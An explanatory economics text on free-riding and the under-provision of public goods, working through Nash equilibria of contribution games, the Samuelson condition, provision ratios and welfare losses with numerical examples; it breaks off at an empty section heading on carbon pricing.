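# Free-riding and the under-provision of public goods: solving for the Nash equilibrium, counting free riders and comparing their rates

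## Public goods, voluntary contributions and Nash equilibrium

A public good is a good that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which people who have not paid cannot be excluded. Street lighting is the usual example. When self-interested people decide separately how much to pay towards such a good, they usually end up with less of it than they would want as a group. Economists call this shortfall under-provision and attribute it to free-riding, which roughly means enjoying what others pay for while paying nothing. They can calculate the shortfall using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The calculation relies on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

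### What makes a good public

Non-rivalry means that one person's use of a good leaves no less for others. In an example from CORE Econ's online textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a street light helps a walker find the way just as well if someone else passed under it a minute earlier. The other property is non-excludability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by a street light he pays for.

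Fish in the sea are non-excludable too, since nobody can easily keep other boats out, but they are rival because a fish caught by one crew can't be caught by another. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. Its users tend to take too much, and in the worst case they use it up, whereas a public good is under-provided because people give too little. A cinema showing with empty seats is non-rival but excludable. One more viewer takes nothing from the rest, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, so it can cover its costs through ticket sales.

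Few real goods fit the definition perfectly. Roads get congested, and digital technology can now exclude non-payers from radio broadcasts that anyone with a receiver could once pick up. Authors also differ on which property matters. Paul Samuelson, who set out the mathematical theory in a short 1954 paper, defined "collective consumption goods" by non-rivalry alone. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-property definition to the economist Richard Musgrave, who first used it in 1969. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, relied on non-excludability alone, so a higher market price counts as a public good for the firms in an industry even though they compete for sales.

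Readers of a paper on free-riding should check which definition of a public good it uses, because non-excludability and non-rivalry have different effects. Non-excludability gives people a reason not to pay. Non-rivalry means that the good's value to the group is the sum of its value to each member, and under-provision is a loss because of that sum.

### Two people, four outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 each. Each can keep the 10 or pay it towards a good that both will use. Every payment of 10 produces a benefit worth 6 to each of them, whoever made the payment. This is a small contribution game, in which each player decides alone how much of an endowment or income to give to a public good. The table below shows the gains and losses compared with neither of them paying, with Ana's first in each cell.

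| | Ben pays | Ben does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana pays** | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| **Ana does not pay** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If Ana and Ben both pay 10, they each receive 6 from each contribution, or 12 in total, and gain 2. If only Ana pays, she receives 6 for her 10 and loses 4, while Ben gains 6 without paying.

A player's best reply is the contribution that gives that player the highest payoff, taking the others' contributions as fixed. If Ben pays, Ana gets 2 by paying and 6 by not paying. If Ben does not pay, she gets −4 by paying and 0 by not paying. Her best reply in both cases is not to pay, because paying costs her 4, the 10 she hands over less the 6 that comes back to her.

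A dominant strategy is a choice that is a best reply to whatever the others might do. Not paying is dominant for Ana and, because the game is symmetrical, for Ben too. Neither needs to guess what the other will do, trust the other or know the other's payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of contributions in which each is a best reply to the others. In a table this size, we can find the equilibria by checking each cell for a player who would gain by switching alone. If both players pay, either could raise their payoff from 2 to 6 by not paying. If only one pays, that player could raise their payoff from −4 to 0 by not paying. If neither pays, a player who switched to paying would fall from 0 to −4. The only equilibrium is therefore for neither to pay, and the good is not provided.

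If both players pay, each gets 2, whereas each gets 0 in the equilibrium, where neither pays. One outcome is Pareto superior to another if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto efficient if no available outcome is Pareto superior to it. The equilibrium is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. The two outcomes in which only one player pays are efficient because any change would leave the player who gets 6 worse off. Pareto efficiency is thus a weak standard that has nothing to do with fairness. The two players' payoffs add up to 4 if both pay, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does.

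### The mechanism

A contributor bears the whole cost of a contribution but receives only part of its benefit. Ana's contribution of 10 produces a benefit of 12, so it is worthwhile for the pair. But 6 of the 12 goes to Ben, and a self-interested Ana compares only her own 6 with the 10 she pays. Ben reasons the same way, so neither contributes, although each contribution would be worth making if one person received all of its benefit.

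This happens only when a contribution costs more than the contributor gets back but less than the whole group gets, as 10 lies between 6 and 12. If each payment were worth 11 to each person, both would pay without any prompting. At a value of 4 to each, the pair would get back only 8 for every 10 paid and would be right not to pay.

The same logic holds with more players. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes four farmers who share an irrigation system. Each can contribute $10, which raises the crop on every one of the four farms by $8. If two of her neighbours contribute, a farmer gets $16 by staying out and $14 by joining in. She is $2 better off staying out however many others contribute, so nobody contributes and everyone gets nothing, though each would have gained $22 if all four had contributed.

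Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Its prediction applies to people who care only about their own payoffs in the table and who play once. CORE Econ reports that around 20% or more of players cooperate in one-shot, two-player prisoner's dilemma experiments, and around 50% do when the same two people play repeatedly. Some cooperators may be altruistic, and others may want a reputation for cooperating. If Ana is pleased that Ben gets his 6, her return is more than her own 6, and the calculation has to use different numbers.

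### Equilibrium without a dominant strategy

Dominant strategies make the two-person example easy to solve, but a Nash equilibrium can exist even when a player has none. In another of CORE Econ's games, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between rice and cassava. Anil does best with cassava if Bala grows rice, and with rice if Bala grows cassava, so he has no dominant strategy. Bala does best with rice either way. In equilibrium Anil grows cassava and Bala grows rice, and each earns 6, the highest payoff either could get in the game. A Nash equilibrium can therefore be efficient, depending on the payoffs, so one has to show that the equilibrium of a contribution game is inefficient.

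Contribution games can lack a dominant strategy too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of policing. When millions of people pay for a police force, someone may prefer to benefit from it without paying. With no police, the same person might find it worthwhile to join a local vigilante group. The best reply depends on what others give, but a free-rider problem can still arise.

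John Nash defined the equilibrium in 1950 and proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one, provided the players may choose at random. His proof does not show how players would get there. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no process of adjustment that meets a few minimal requirements leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Ana and Ben do not face this problem because each can work out the dominant strategy alone. Where best replies depend on other people's choices, nobody has a reason to move from the equilibrium, but it takes a further argument or an experiment to show that people reach it.

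### Samuelson and Olson

Long before free-riding was treated mathematically, David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they hold in common, but that a thousand never will, since each will look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Musgrave set out the modern argument in a footnote of 1939. If many people pay for a public service, one of them can pay less without noticeably affecting it, but if everybody reasons this way the service shrinks. Writers on public finance at the time still treated people who paid less for this reason as a "pathological" group, and Musgrave assumed that everyone behaved like them only for the sake of argument.

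In 1954 Samuelson stated exactly what the best amount of a public good is, and argued that no system of separate decisions would find it. People buy as much bread as is worth having at its price, and someone who pretends not to care for bread goes without, so purchases reveal what people want. With a public good, everybody gets the same amount, and the efficient amount depends on the sum of everyone's valuations. Charging each person according to their valuation would pay for it. But nobody can observe valuations, and each person has a selfish reason "to give false signals", a phrase of Samuelson's that *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes.

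To see how the false signals work, suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 6 each to Ana and Ben. A collector asks each what it is worth to them, goes ahead if the answers add up to at least 10, and splits the cost in proportion to the answers. If both are honest, each pays 5 and gains 1. If Ana says 4 while Ben honestly says 6, the project still goes ahead, but Ana pays 4 and gains 2, while Ben pays 6 and gains nothing. If both say 4, the answers add up to 8, and the collector cancels a project worth 12 to them together.

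Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, stresses how negative Samuelson's conclusion was. Someone with enough knowledge could identify the best amount of a public good, but markets and voluntary payment both fail to, and Samuelson did not say what would succeed. He considered training citizens to report their valuations honestly, but saw that nobody could rely on them to keep doing so. A year later he summed up his result as the "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to reach the optimum.

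Mancur Olson, also an American economist, extended the argument beyond government services to trade unions, farm lobbies, cartels and any other group with a common aim. He rejected the usual assumption among political scientists and sociologists that people who share an interest will act together to further it, just as one person acts on his or her own interest. In a large group without coercion or some separate reward for taking part, he argued, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even if they agree completely on what those interests are. If a tariff passes, a farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone are unlikely to decide whether it passes. Olson's best evidence was that no major state in modern history had managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism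 it could call on.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label is too strong, because Olson exempted small groups, whose members might provide some of a common good for themselves, though usually less than the best amount. He also expected the burden to fall unevenly, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The member who wants the good most pays for some of it, and the others, who already benefit from that amount, add little or nothing.

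Ana and Ben pay nothing, although no group could be smaller, because each member's decision depends on how their own return compares with the cost. Group size matters only so far as it affects that return. Ana's return is 6 on every 10, from the first payment to the last. In *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a later summary for an economics dictionary, the small group is two large firms that gain equally from any favour the government does their industry. Suppose the first 10 of lobbying brings the industry 30. Each firm gets 15, so either would spend the money alone. If the next 10 brings only 16, each firm would get 8, so neither will spend it, although together they would come out 6 ahead. Olson thought that two firms would probably bargain their way past that point, because each can see what the other is doing. Firms that decide separately stop there, with some of the good but less than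 the efficient amount. The stopping point depends on how fast the value of another unit falls as the total grows.

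## Solving a contribution game for its Nash equilibrium

The amount of a public good that a group provides depends on how much each member values an additional unit, so solving a contribution game starts with a payoff function, which gives a player's payoff for every possible set of contributions. In the standard models, each player has an income w, gives g to the public good and consumes the remaining w − g privately. One unit of income buys one unit of the good. The total contribution is G = g + H, where H is the amount the other players give. The players choose at the same time, and each knows the others' incomes and payoff functions.

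The solution takes four steps:

1. Write each player's payoff in terms of g and H.
2. Hold H fixed and find the g that gives the highest payoff. If the payoff traces a smooth hill as g rises, this is the top of the hill, where the slope is zero.
3. Keep g within its limits. Nobody can give less than nothing or more than their income, so a negative answer becomes 0 and an answer above w becomes w.
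4. Find a set of contributions that satisfies every player's best reply at once.

Mathematicians call the set in the last step a fixed point, because working out everyone's best reply to it produces the same set. The limits in the third step determine the answer in all three games below.

### Linear payoffs

In the simplest contribution games, every unit of the public good is worth the same. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, regardless of who contributed it. If a player contributes g and the other three contribute H, for a total of G = g + H, the player's payoff is 20 − g + 0.4G = 20 − 0.6g + 0.4H.

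Each token given lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6, whatever H is. The payoff is a straight line that falls as g rises, so giving nothing is a dominant strategy, as it was for Ana and Ben. All four players give nothing and earn 20 each. If they all gave everything, the project would hold 80 tokens and each player would earn 0.4 × 80 = 32. A player who kept 20 tokens while the other three gave all of theirs would earn 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the three givers would earn 24 each.

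The 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return, which is the amount that one unit given to the public good pays back to each player, including the giver. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994), players divided tokens between a private account, which paid one cent per token, and a group account, whose earnings all players shared equally. The paper defines the return as a ratio of benefit to cost, which here is what one more token in the group account pays each player, divided by what it would have earned in the private account. Comparing two experiments requires this division, because a group account that pays half a cent per player gives a return of 0.5 if private tokens are worth one cent and 0.25 if they are worth two.

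Let m be the marginal per-capita return and n the number of players. A token costs the giver 1, returns m to the giver and brings the whole group nm. The game is a dilemma when m is below 1 and nm is above 1, so m lies between 1/n and 1. With four players, m lies between 0.25 and 1, and at 0.4 the group gets back 1.6 for each token. In Ana and Ben's game, m is 0.6 and nm is 1.2, while for the four farmers with the irrigation system, m is 0.8 and nm is 3.2.

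If m is above 1, every player gives everything, so g is at its upper limit instead of its lower one. If m is exactly 1, players are indifferent to how much they give, so every set of contributions is an equilibrium.

If the group account pays out a fixed total per token, split equally, a larger group lowers m but leaves nm unchanged. With a payout of 1.6, m is 0.4 for four players and 0.04 for 40. An experimenter who wants to change the number of players without changing each player's incentive has to change the total payout in proportion. Isaac and colleagues ran, among other combinations, groups of 4 with a return of 0.30 and groups of 40 with a return of 0.03. Both have a group return of 1.2 and an equilibrium contribution of zero.

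The players made the decision ten times, and the equilibrium contribution is still zero in every round. In the tenth round there is no later round to influence, so the one-round argument applies. Nothing done in the ninth round can change what happens in the tenth, so the argument applies there too, and so on back to the first. This reasoning assumes that all the players know how many rounds there are and expect one another to reason in the same way.

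### Quasi-linear payoffs

The first street light on a dark road is worth more than the tenth. A quasi-linear payoff allows for this by letting the value of another unit of the good fall as G grows, while each unit of private consumption stays worth 1. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) uses the form a ln G + w − g, where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the player values the good. Another unit of the good is then worth a/G to that player. If incomes are large enough not to limit anyone's contribution, w is a constant and can be dropped, leaving a ln G − g.

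In an example with three players, a equals 10, 8 and 2. Giving another unit costs a player 1 and brings a benefit of a/G, so it is worthwhile until G reaches a. Each player's target for the total is therefore a, regardless of who contributes. The best reply is to give a − H, or nothing if the others have already reached the target, which is the larger of a − H and 0.

In equilibrium the player with a = 10 gives 10, the other two give nothing, and G = 10. The first player faces H = 0 and wants a total of 10. The others face H = 10, which is above their targets of 8 and 2. This equilibrium is unique. If the total were below 10, the first player would add to it. If it were above 10, any giver would give less. At exactly 10, only the first player would give.

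Leaving incomes aside, the player who pays for the whole good gets 10 ln 10 − 10, or about 13.0, while the player with a = 8 contributes nothing and gets 8 ln 10, or about 18.4. This is an extreme form of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. A small difference in how much the players value the good is enough to produce it, since a player with a = 9.9 would also contribute nothing.

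The result depends partly on the first player's income and on the players valuing the good differently. If the first player had only 6 to give, that player would give all 6, the player with a = 8 would add 2, and the total would be 8. If two players had a = 10, the total would still be 10, but any split of it between those two would be an equilibrium, so the equilibrium would not be unique.

The last assumption is that everyone chooses at the same time. If the player with a = 10 instead goes first, gives nothing and cannot change this later, the player with a = 8 will give 8, and the first player gets 10 ln 8, about 20.8, rather than 13.0. This outcome is not an equilibrium when everyone chooses at the same time, because the player with a = 10 would do better by adding 2 to the other's 8. Varian's main theorem is that committing to contributions in turn typically leads to a smaller total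 than choosing simultaneously.

### Logarithmic payoffs and the five-person example

In the quasi-linear game, a richer player gives no more than a poorer one with the same a. Income affects giving only if each further unit of private consumption is worth less than the last. The payoff ln G + ln(w − g) has this property. The five-person example, which later sections also use, has this payoff and incomes of 10, 20, 40, 40 and 60.

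Giving one more unit adds 1/G to a player's payoff through the public good and subtracts 1/(w − g) through lost private consumption. A giver's payoff is highest where the two are equal, so w − g = G, and the giver keeps as much as the total amount of the good. Replacing G with g + H, where H is what the others give, and solving for g yields g = (w − H)/2. The best reply is the larger of 0 and this amount. A player with an income of 40 gives 20 if the others give nothing, 5 if they give 30, and nothing if they give 40 or more.

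The five best replies cannot simply be solved as five equations, because some of them may be stuck at zero and it is not obvious in advance which. It helps to go back to w − g = G. Every giver contributes w − G, so only players with an income above G give, and the givers must be the richest players. If the k richest give, adding up their contributions yields

G = (sum of the k highest incomes) − kG, and therefore G = (sum of the k highest incomes) / (k + 1).

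The table tries each k in turn.

| Number assumed to give (k) | Sum of their incomes | G | Contribution of the poorest of them | Income of the next player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 40 |
| 3 | 140 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 32 | −12 | 10 |
| 5 | 170 | 28.3 | −18.3 | none |

A value of k is consistent if everyone assumed to give has a positive contribution and the next player's income is no higher than G. With k = 1 or 2, a player with an income of 40 is assumed to give nothing but would want to give. With k = 4 or 5, at least one contribution is negative. Only k = 3 passes both tests. The total G is then 35, the player with 60 gives 25, the two players with 40 give 5 each, and the players with 20 and 10 give nothing.

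The best replies confirm it. The richest player faces H = 10 and gives half of 50, which is 25. Each player with 40 faces H = 30 and gives half of 10, which is 5. The other two face H = 35, which is more than their incomes, so they give 0. All five have 35 of the public good, and each of the three givers also keeps 35 for private consumption, although their incomes differ.

The third column rises to 35 and then falls, and the equilibrium is always at the peak. G is the average of the k incomes and one extra zero, so including the next player's income raises G exactly when that income is above the current G. This is also the condition for that player to give.

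### The mistake of assuming that everyone gives

A common shortcut is to skip the third step of the procedure, set every player's slope to zero and solve all the equations together. In the five-person example, this means taking k = 5, which gives G = 28.3. The richest player contributes 31.7, each of the two players with 40 contributes 11.7, the player with 20 contributes −8.3 and the player with 10 contributes −18.3. The two poorest players would therefore withdraw 26.7 of the 55 that the other three put in.

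The error is easy to miss for a reader who sees only the total, G = 28.3, which is a fifth below the true equilibrium. Replacing the negative contributions with zeros and keeping the rest doesn't fix it. The three givers would then contribute 55 between them, and the richest, facing 23.3 from the other two, would want to cut their contribution from 31.7 to 18.3. Once some players are at zero, the others' contributions have to be solved again.

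*An Alternative Algorithm for Identifying Free Riders* (Shrestha and Cheong, 2007) proposes solving for this faulty "no-free-rider" outcome to identify what may be a large share of the free riders at once. In the logarithmic game, a player whose contribution comes out negative gives nothing in the true equilibrium, since the k = 5 total can never exceed the highest figure in the column. But a player whose contribution comes out positive may also give nothing. If a sixth player with an income of 30 joined the example, the calculation for six givers would produce G = 28.6 and a contribution of 1.4 from the newcomer. In the true equilibrium, G stays at 35 and the newcomer gives nothing.

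Ranking by income works in the table because the five players have the same payoff function. For players with different tastes, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian suggested in 1986 picking any set of players, solving the game as though exactly those players gave, checking the result against everyone's best reply, and trying another set if the check fails. Five players can form 31 sets. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, call this "time-consuming and frustrating" and instead rank players by their free rider inducing supply, the amount the others would have to give before a player stopped giving. This amount equals the player's income in the logarithmic game and a in the quasi-linear game. A player with an income of 20 and the payoff 3 ln G + ln(w − g) would stop only when the others gave 60, and so would rank level with the richest player in the example.

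The player at the top of the ranking always gives. For each player after that, Andreoni and McGuire compare the income that the players down to this one would need to sustain a total equal to this player's stopping point with the income they actually have. In the logarithmic game, k givers who sustain a total G need (k + 1)G, since each keeps G and together they pay for G. In the example, the top two players would need 3 × 40 = 120 to sustain the second player's stopping point of 40. They have only 100, so the total will fall short of 40 and the second player gives. The third also gives, because 4 × 40 = 160 is more than the 140 available. For the fourth, 5 × 20 = 100 is less than the 160 available, so this player gives nothing, and neither does anyone ranked lower. The method identifies the givers first, so the equilibrium has to be solved only once.

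### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

Trying every k in the table shows which k gives an equilibrium for five particular people. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that every game in a class of contribution games has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so there is only one possible total and one possible set of givers. In their model, any number of players divide their incomes between one private good and one public good, and the amount of the public good is the sum of what they give.

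The main assumption is that both goods are normal, meaning that people want more of each as they get richer. When the others contribute H in total, a player with income w is in the position of someone with w + H to spend on the two goods, except that H cannot be turned into private consumption. If w + H goes up by 1, the player wants more of both goods, so the desired total G rises by between 0 and 1. In the logarithmic game it rises by a half. So when others give 1 more, a giver cuts back, but by less than 1.

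The proof that an equilibrium exists uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any list of contributions, each between zero and the player's income, can be replaced by the list of best replies to it. The new list lies within the same limits, and a small change in the old list makes only a small change in the new one. By Brouwer's theorem, at least one list is therefore left unchanged, and an unchanged list is a Nash equilibrium. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) gives a graphical version of the proof for two players. Their best-reply curves are unbroken, and one starts on one side of the other and ends on the opposite side, so they must cross. Normality limits their slopes so that they cross only once.

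With more players, uniqueness can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a game had two equilibria with different total contributions. Because both goods are normal, anyone who gives in the equilibrium with the larger total would want less private consumption when the total is smaller, and so would have to give more. These people's contributions in the equilibrium with the smaller total would then add up to more than the larger total, which is impossible.

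Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) used this idea in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* to give a new proof of their 1986 theorem, which takes less than two pages. Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser had independently told them that the theorem was right but its proof was wrong. The three economists preferred to think of the old proof as "unduly opaque rather than wrong".

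Anyone who relies on the theorem should check normality first, because some popular payoff functions violate it. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed the 1986 paper, note that uniqueness cannot be established without it. In the quasi-linear game, a player who gets richer wants no more of the public good, so two players with a = 10 could split the cost in any way. The total was still unique, and U proves this for payoffs of this kind in *Private-gift equilibria in the private provision of public goods*, a dissertation that drops the requirement that the public good be normal. The problem can be worse if people want less of the public good as they get richer, and Ley draws a two-player case with three equilibria.

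Other economists have extended the theorem. Allouch proves existence and uniqueness for people in a network who benefit only from what their direct neighbours give, under a stronger form of the normality assumption. Barbieri and Malueg do so for players who do not know one another's incomes.

### Working with the total alone

The usual method treats each player's contribution as a response to what the others give, so a game with 100 players has 100 unknown contributions that depend on one another. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, reduce these to one unknown, the total contribution G. They can do this because players in these games care about the others' contributions only through the total. They work out what each player would give in an equilibrium with total G, which includes that player's own contribution.

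A player's replacement value at a total of G is the player's income minus the private consumption the player would choose alongside G, or zero if that is negative. If this amount were taken out of the total, the player's best reply would be to put exactly that amount back. Cornes and Hartley call the function that gives this value for each G the replacement function. In the five-person example, the value is the larger of w − G and 0. The richest player's value at a total of 35 is 25, because removing 25 leaves 10, and the best reply to 10 is 25.

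The sum of the five replacement values is the amount that the players would together contribute if the total were G, so G is an equilibrium total if the sum equals G. The search can begin at 30, the amount the richest player would give alone, because that player would want to add to any smaller total. At G = 30 the replacement values are 30, 10, 10, 0 and 0, and their sum is 50, which is more than G. At G = 40 only the richest player gives, and the sum is 20, which is less than G. At G = 35 the values are 25, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and their sum is 35, so the equilibrium total is 35.

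The same calculation also proves that the equilibrium exists and is unique. When both goods are normal, each player's replacement value falls continuously as G rises, until it reaches zero and stays there, so the sum of these values falls continuously too. When G equals the largest amount that any player would give alone, the sum is at least G. As G rises from there, the sum must equal G exactly once. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, present this as a replacement for both halves of the 1986 argument, with no need for Brouwer's theorem or a separate proof of uniqueness.

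The same method works when players have different tastes, because their replacement functions can still be added together. Suppose the player with an income of 20 had the payoff 3 ln G + ln(w − g) while the other four kept theirs. This player's replacement value would be 20 − G/3. Between G = 30 and G = 40, the sum would be 160 − 10G/3, which equals G at 36.9. The richest player would give 23.1, the players with 40 would give 3.1 each, and the player with 20 would give 7.7, more than twice as much as players with double the income. Ranking players by income would therefore put the givers in the wrong order.

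The approach works only if the total determines each player's contribution. With quasi-linear payoffs it does not, because when G is 10, any contribution from 0 to 10 can be a best response for a player with a = 10. Cornes and Hartley's 2007 paper adapts the method to goods that are not the sum of contributions, including one where the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody, as the lowest section of a sea wall does. That game has a range of equilibria, since nobody gains by giving more than the least generous player.

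## Showing that the equilibrium provides too little, and by how much

The five people in the example end up with 35 units of the public good. Whether that is too little depends on what one more unit would be worth to all five together. A person's marginal value, or marginal rate of substitution, is the most private consumption they could give up for one more unit of the good without being worse off. With the payoff ln G + ln x, where x is what the person keeps, it is 1/G divided by 1/x, or x/G.

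In equilibrium the three givers each keep 35, so their marginal value is 35/35, or 1. The other two people keep 20 and 10, and their marginal values are 0.57 and 0.29. A 36th unit would be worth about 3.86 to the group and would cost 1. No one buys it, because it is worth at most 1 to any one person. But if all five paid 0.2 towards it, everyone would gain, including the poorest, to whom it is worth 0.29.

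### The Samuelson condition

The same reasoning gives a general test. Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, derives it for two people by making one as well off as possible while holding the other's payoff fixed. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering one more unit, which costs 1. Ben can give up private consumption equal to his marginal value and be no worse off, so Ana has to cover only 1 minus that value. The unit is worth it to her as long as her own marginal value is larger than the amount she has to cover. She stops adding units when the two marginal values add up to exactly 1.

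The Samuelson condition for an efficient amount of the good is that people's marginal values add up to its marginal cost, however many people there are. If the sum is higher, the group can share the cost of another unit so that each person pays less than it is worth to them. If the sum is lower, the group can cut the good by one unit and divide the savings so that everyone is better off.

The two conditions look like this when a unit of the good costs 1:

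- Equilibrium: each giver's own marginal value is 1, and each non-contributor's is 1 or less.
- Efficiency: everybody's marginal values add up to 1.

With k givers, the marginal values in equilibrium add up to at least k. The sum equals 1, as efficiency requires, only if there is a single giver and nobody else places any value on another unit. In every other equilibrium with givers, the sum is above 1 and the group could gain by providing more of the good.

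If nobody gives, the sum can still be above 1. In the four-player linear game, a token is worth 1.6 to the group however many tokens are already in the project, so the sum never falls to 1 and the efficient amount is all 80 tokens.

### The provision ratio

The provision ratio is the equilibrium amount divided by the efficient amount. In the five-person example, the marginal values add up to the group's total private consumption divided by G. Total income is 170, so total private consumption is 170 − G. The Samuelson condition is then (170 − G)/G = 1, which gives an efficient amount of 85. The equilibrium amount is 35, so the provision ratio is 35/85, or 41%.

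In the quasi-linear game with a = 10, 8 and 2, the condition is 10/G + 8/G + 2/G = 1, which gives an efficient amount of 20. The equilibrium amount is 10, or 50% of the efficient amount. At 10, one more unit would be worth 1 to the player who pays for it and a total of 1 to the other two.

The provision ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it may not show how large the loss is. In a linear game where nobody gives, it is always zero. With four players, 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.26, each player then earns 20 tokens instead of 20.8, a loss of 0.8. At a return of 0.9, each earns 20 instead of 72.

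Experimenters can avoid an equilibrium of zero contributions by using payoffs that flatten out. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, gave each of three players seven tokens and a printed table of payoffs. In the equilibrium, each contributes three tokens and earns 61 cents. If each contributed six, each would earn 109 cents, the most they can all earn by contributing equally. The provision ratio is therefore 9/18, or 50%, and the players earn 56% of that maximum. Six each is not an equilibrium because a player who contributed nothing while the other two gave six each would earn 210 cents.

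### The loss in welfare

Payoffs in cents are easy to compare, but logarithmic payoffs have no such unit. If the five people in the example each had an income of 34, the equilibrium payoff would be ln 28.3 + ln 28.3, or 6.69, and the efficient payoff would be ln 85 + ln 17, or 7.28. Reporting a gain of 9% would be wrong, because measuring incomes in hundreds or in pennies would change the percentage without changing anybody's situation.

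An income measure avoids this problem. If everyone's income rises by the same proportion, the equilibrium amount of the good and each person's private consumption rise in that proportion too. To match the efficient outcome, the product of the two has to rise from 28.3 × 28.3, or 803, to 85 × 17, or 1,445, which is a factor of 1.8. Since both amounts grow together, each has to grow by the square root of 1.8, or 1.34. Each person would therefore need about 34% more income in equilibrium, 45.6 instead of 34, to be as well off as they would be with the efficient amount and their original income.

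With unequal incomes, the loss differs from person to person and depends on how the group shares the cost. If everyone in the original group of five pays half their income, they raise exactly 85. The table shows what each person would then keep, and how much private consumption they would need to be equally well off if the good stayed at 35.

| Income | Private consumption in equilibrium | Private consumption if everyone pays half | Private consumption needed to match this with the good at 35 |
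|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 30 | 72.9 |
| 40 (two people) | 35 | 20 | 48.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.1 |

Everyone gains, including the two people who paid nothing before. The poorest person gives up 5 of their 10 but gets 85 of the good instead of 35, which is as good for them as an increase in private consumption from 10 to 12.1. The richest person gains most, because they already paid 25 in equilibrium and pay only 5 more while the total rises to 85.

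This arrangement is the Lindahl equilibrium of the example. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in the 1920s that each person pay a price per unit equal to their own marginal value. At those prices everyone wants the same amount of the good, and the prices add up to its cost. Here the person with an income of 60 would pay 30/85 per unit, and the one with 10 would pay 5/85. The Lindahl equilibrium is a useful standard of comparison, but its prices depend on valuations that people have a reason to understate.

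Quasi-linear payoffs allow a simpler measure, because a unit of private consumption is worth 1 to everybody, so payoffs can be added. Leaving incomes aside, the three players' payoffs add up to 20 ln 10 − 10, or 36.1, in equilibrium and 20 ln 20 − 20, or 39.9, at the efficient amount. Free-riding leaves the group as much worse off as losing 3.9 units of private consumption would.

A large shortfall in a public good can come with a small loss of welfare. In Prajapati's example, two roommates each divide 10 hours a week between cleaning and reading, and care twice as much about reading (the payoff is the cube root of total cleaning times the two-thirds power of the person's own reading). They clean for 4 hours in total in equilibrium, but the efficient total is 6.67, so the provision ratio is 60%. Each roommate's payoff is 6.35 in equilibrium and 6.67 at the efficient outcome. Because the payoff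 doubles when all the hours double, the gap in payoffs can be measured as a percentage of time. The roommates would need only 5% more time in equilibrium to make up the loss.

### Larger groups

If n people have equal incomes totaling W, the logarithmic game has an equilibrium amount of W/(n + 1) and an efficient amount of W/2. The provision ratio is therefore 2/(n + 1). The table gives the results when each person's income is 34.

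| People | Equilibrium amount | Efficient amount | Provision ratio | Extra income needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.7 | 34 | 67% | 6% |
| 5 | 28.3 | 85 | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 30.9 | 170 | 18% | 74% |
| 100 | 33.7 | 1,700 | 2% | 405% |

As the group grows, the amount of the good rises slowly towards 34, one person's income, while the efficient amount grows in proportion to the number of people who benefit. Each person's contribution falls from 11.3 in a pair to 0.34 in a group of 100. Economists had established that voluntary provision is inefficient before Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's 1986 paper, but Faias and colleagues describe the earlier discussion of group size as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that the total, the contribution per person, and the ratio between the equilibrium and efficient amounts can move in different directions.

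The ratio of the equilibrium amount to the efficient amount depends on the payoffs, and so does how fast free-riding worsens as the group grows. In a quasi-linear game where n people all have the same a, the equilibrium amount is a and the efficient amount is na, so the ratio is 1/n. In the roommates' game it is 3/(2n + 1), which is lower than 2/(n + 1) in any group of two or more because the roommates care less about the public good.

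Prajapati's extension to three roommates uses the wrong efficient total. The paper gives 7.5 hours, or 2.5 each, but the Samuelson condition for three people gives 10 hours, or 3.33 each. A page later, the paper states that the efficient contribution is 3.33 however many people there are. The correct payoffs are 6.80 in equilibrium and 7.63 at the efficient amount, so the loss is 11%, not the 18% in the paper. A quick way to catch such errors is to put the proposed efficient amount back into the condition. At 7.5 hours of cleaning in total and 7.5 hours of reading each, the three marginal values add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the roommates should clean more.

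### Unequal beneficiaries and the price of carbon

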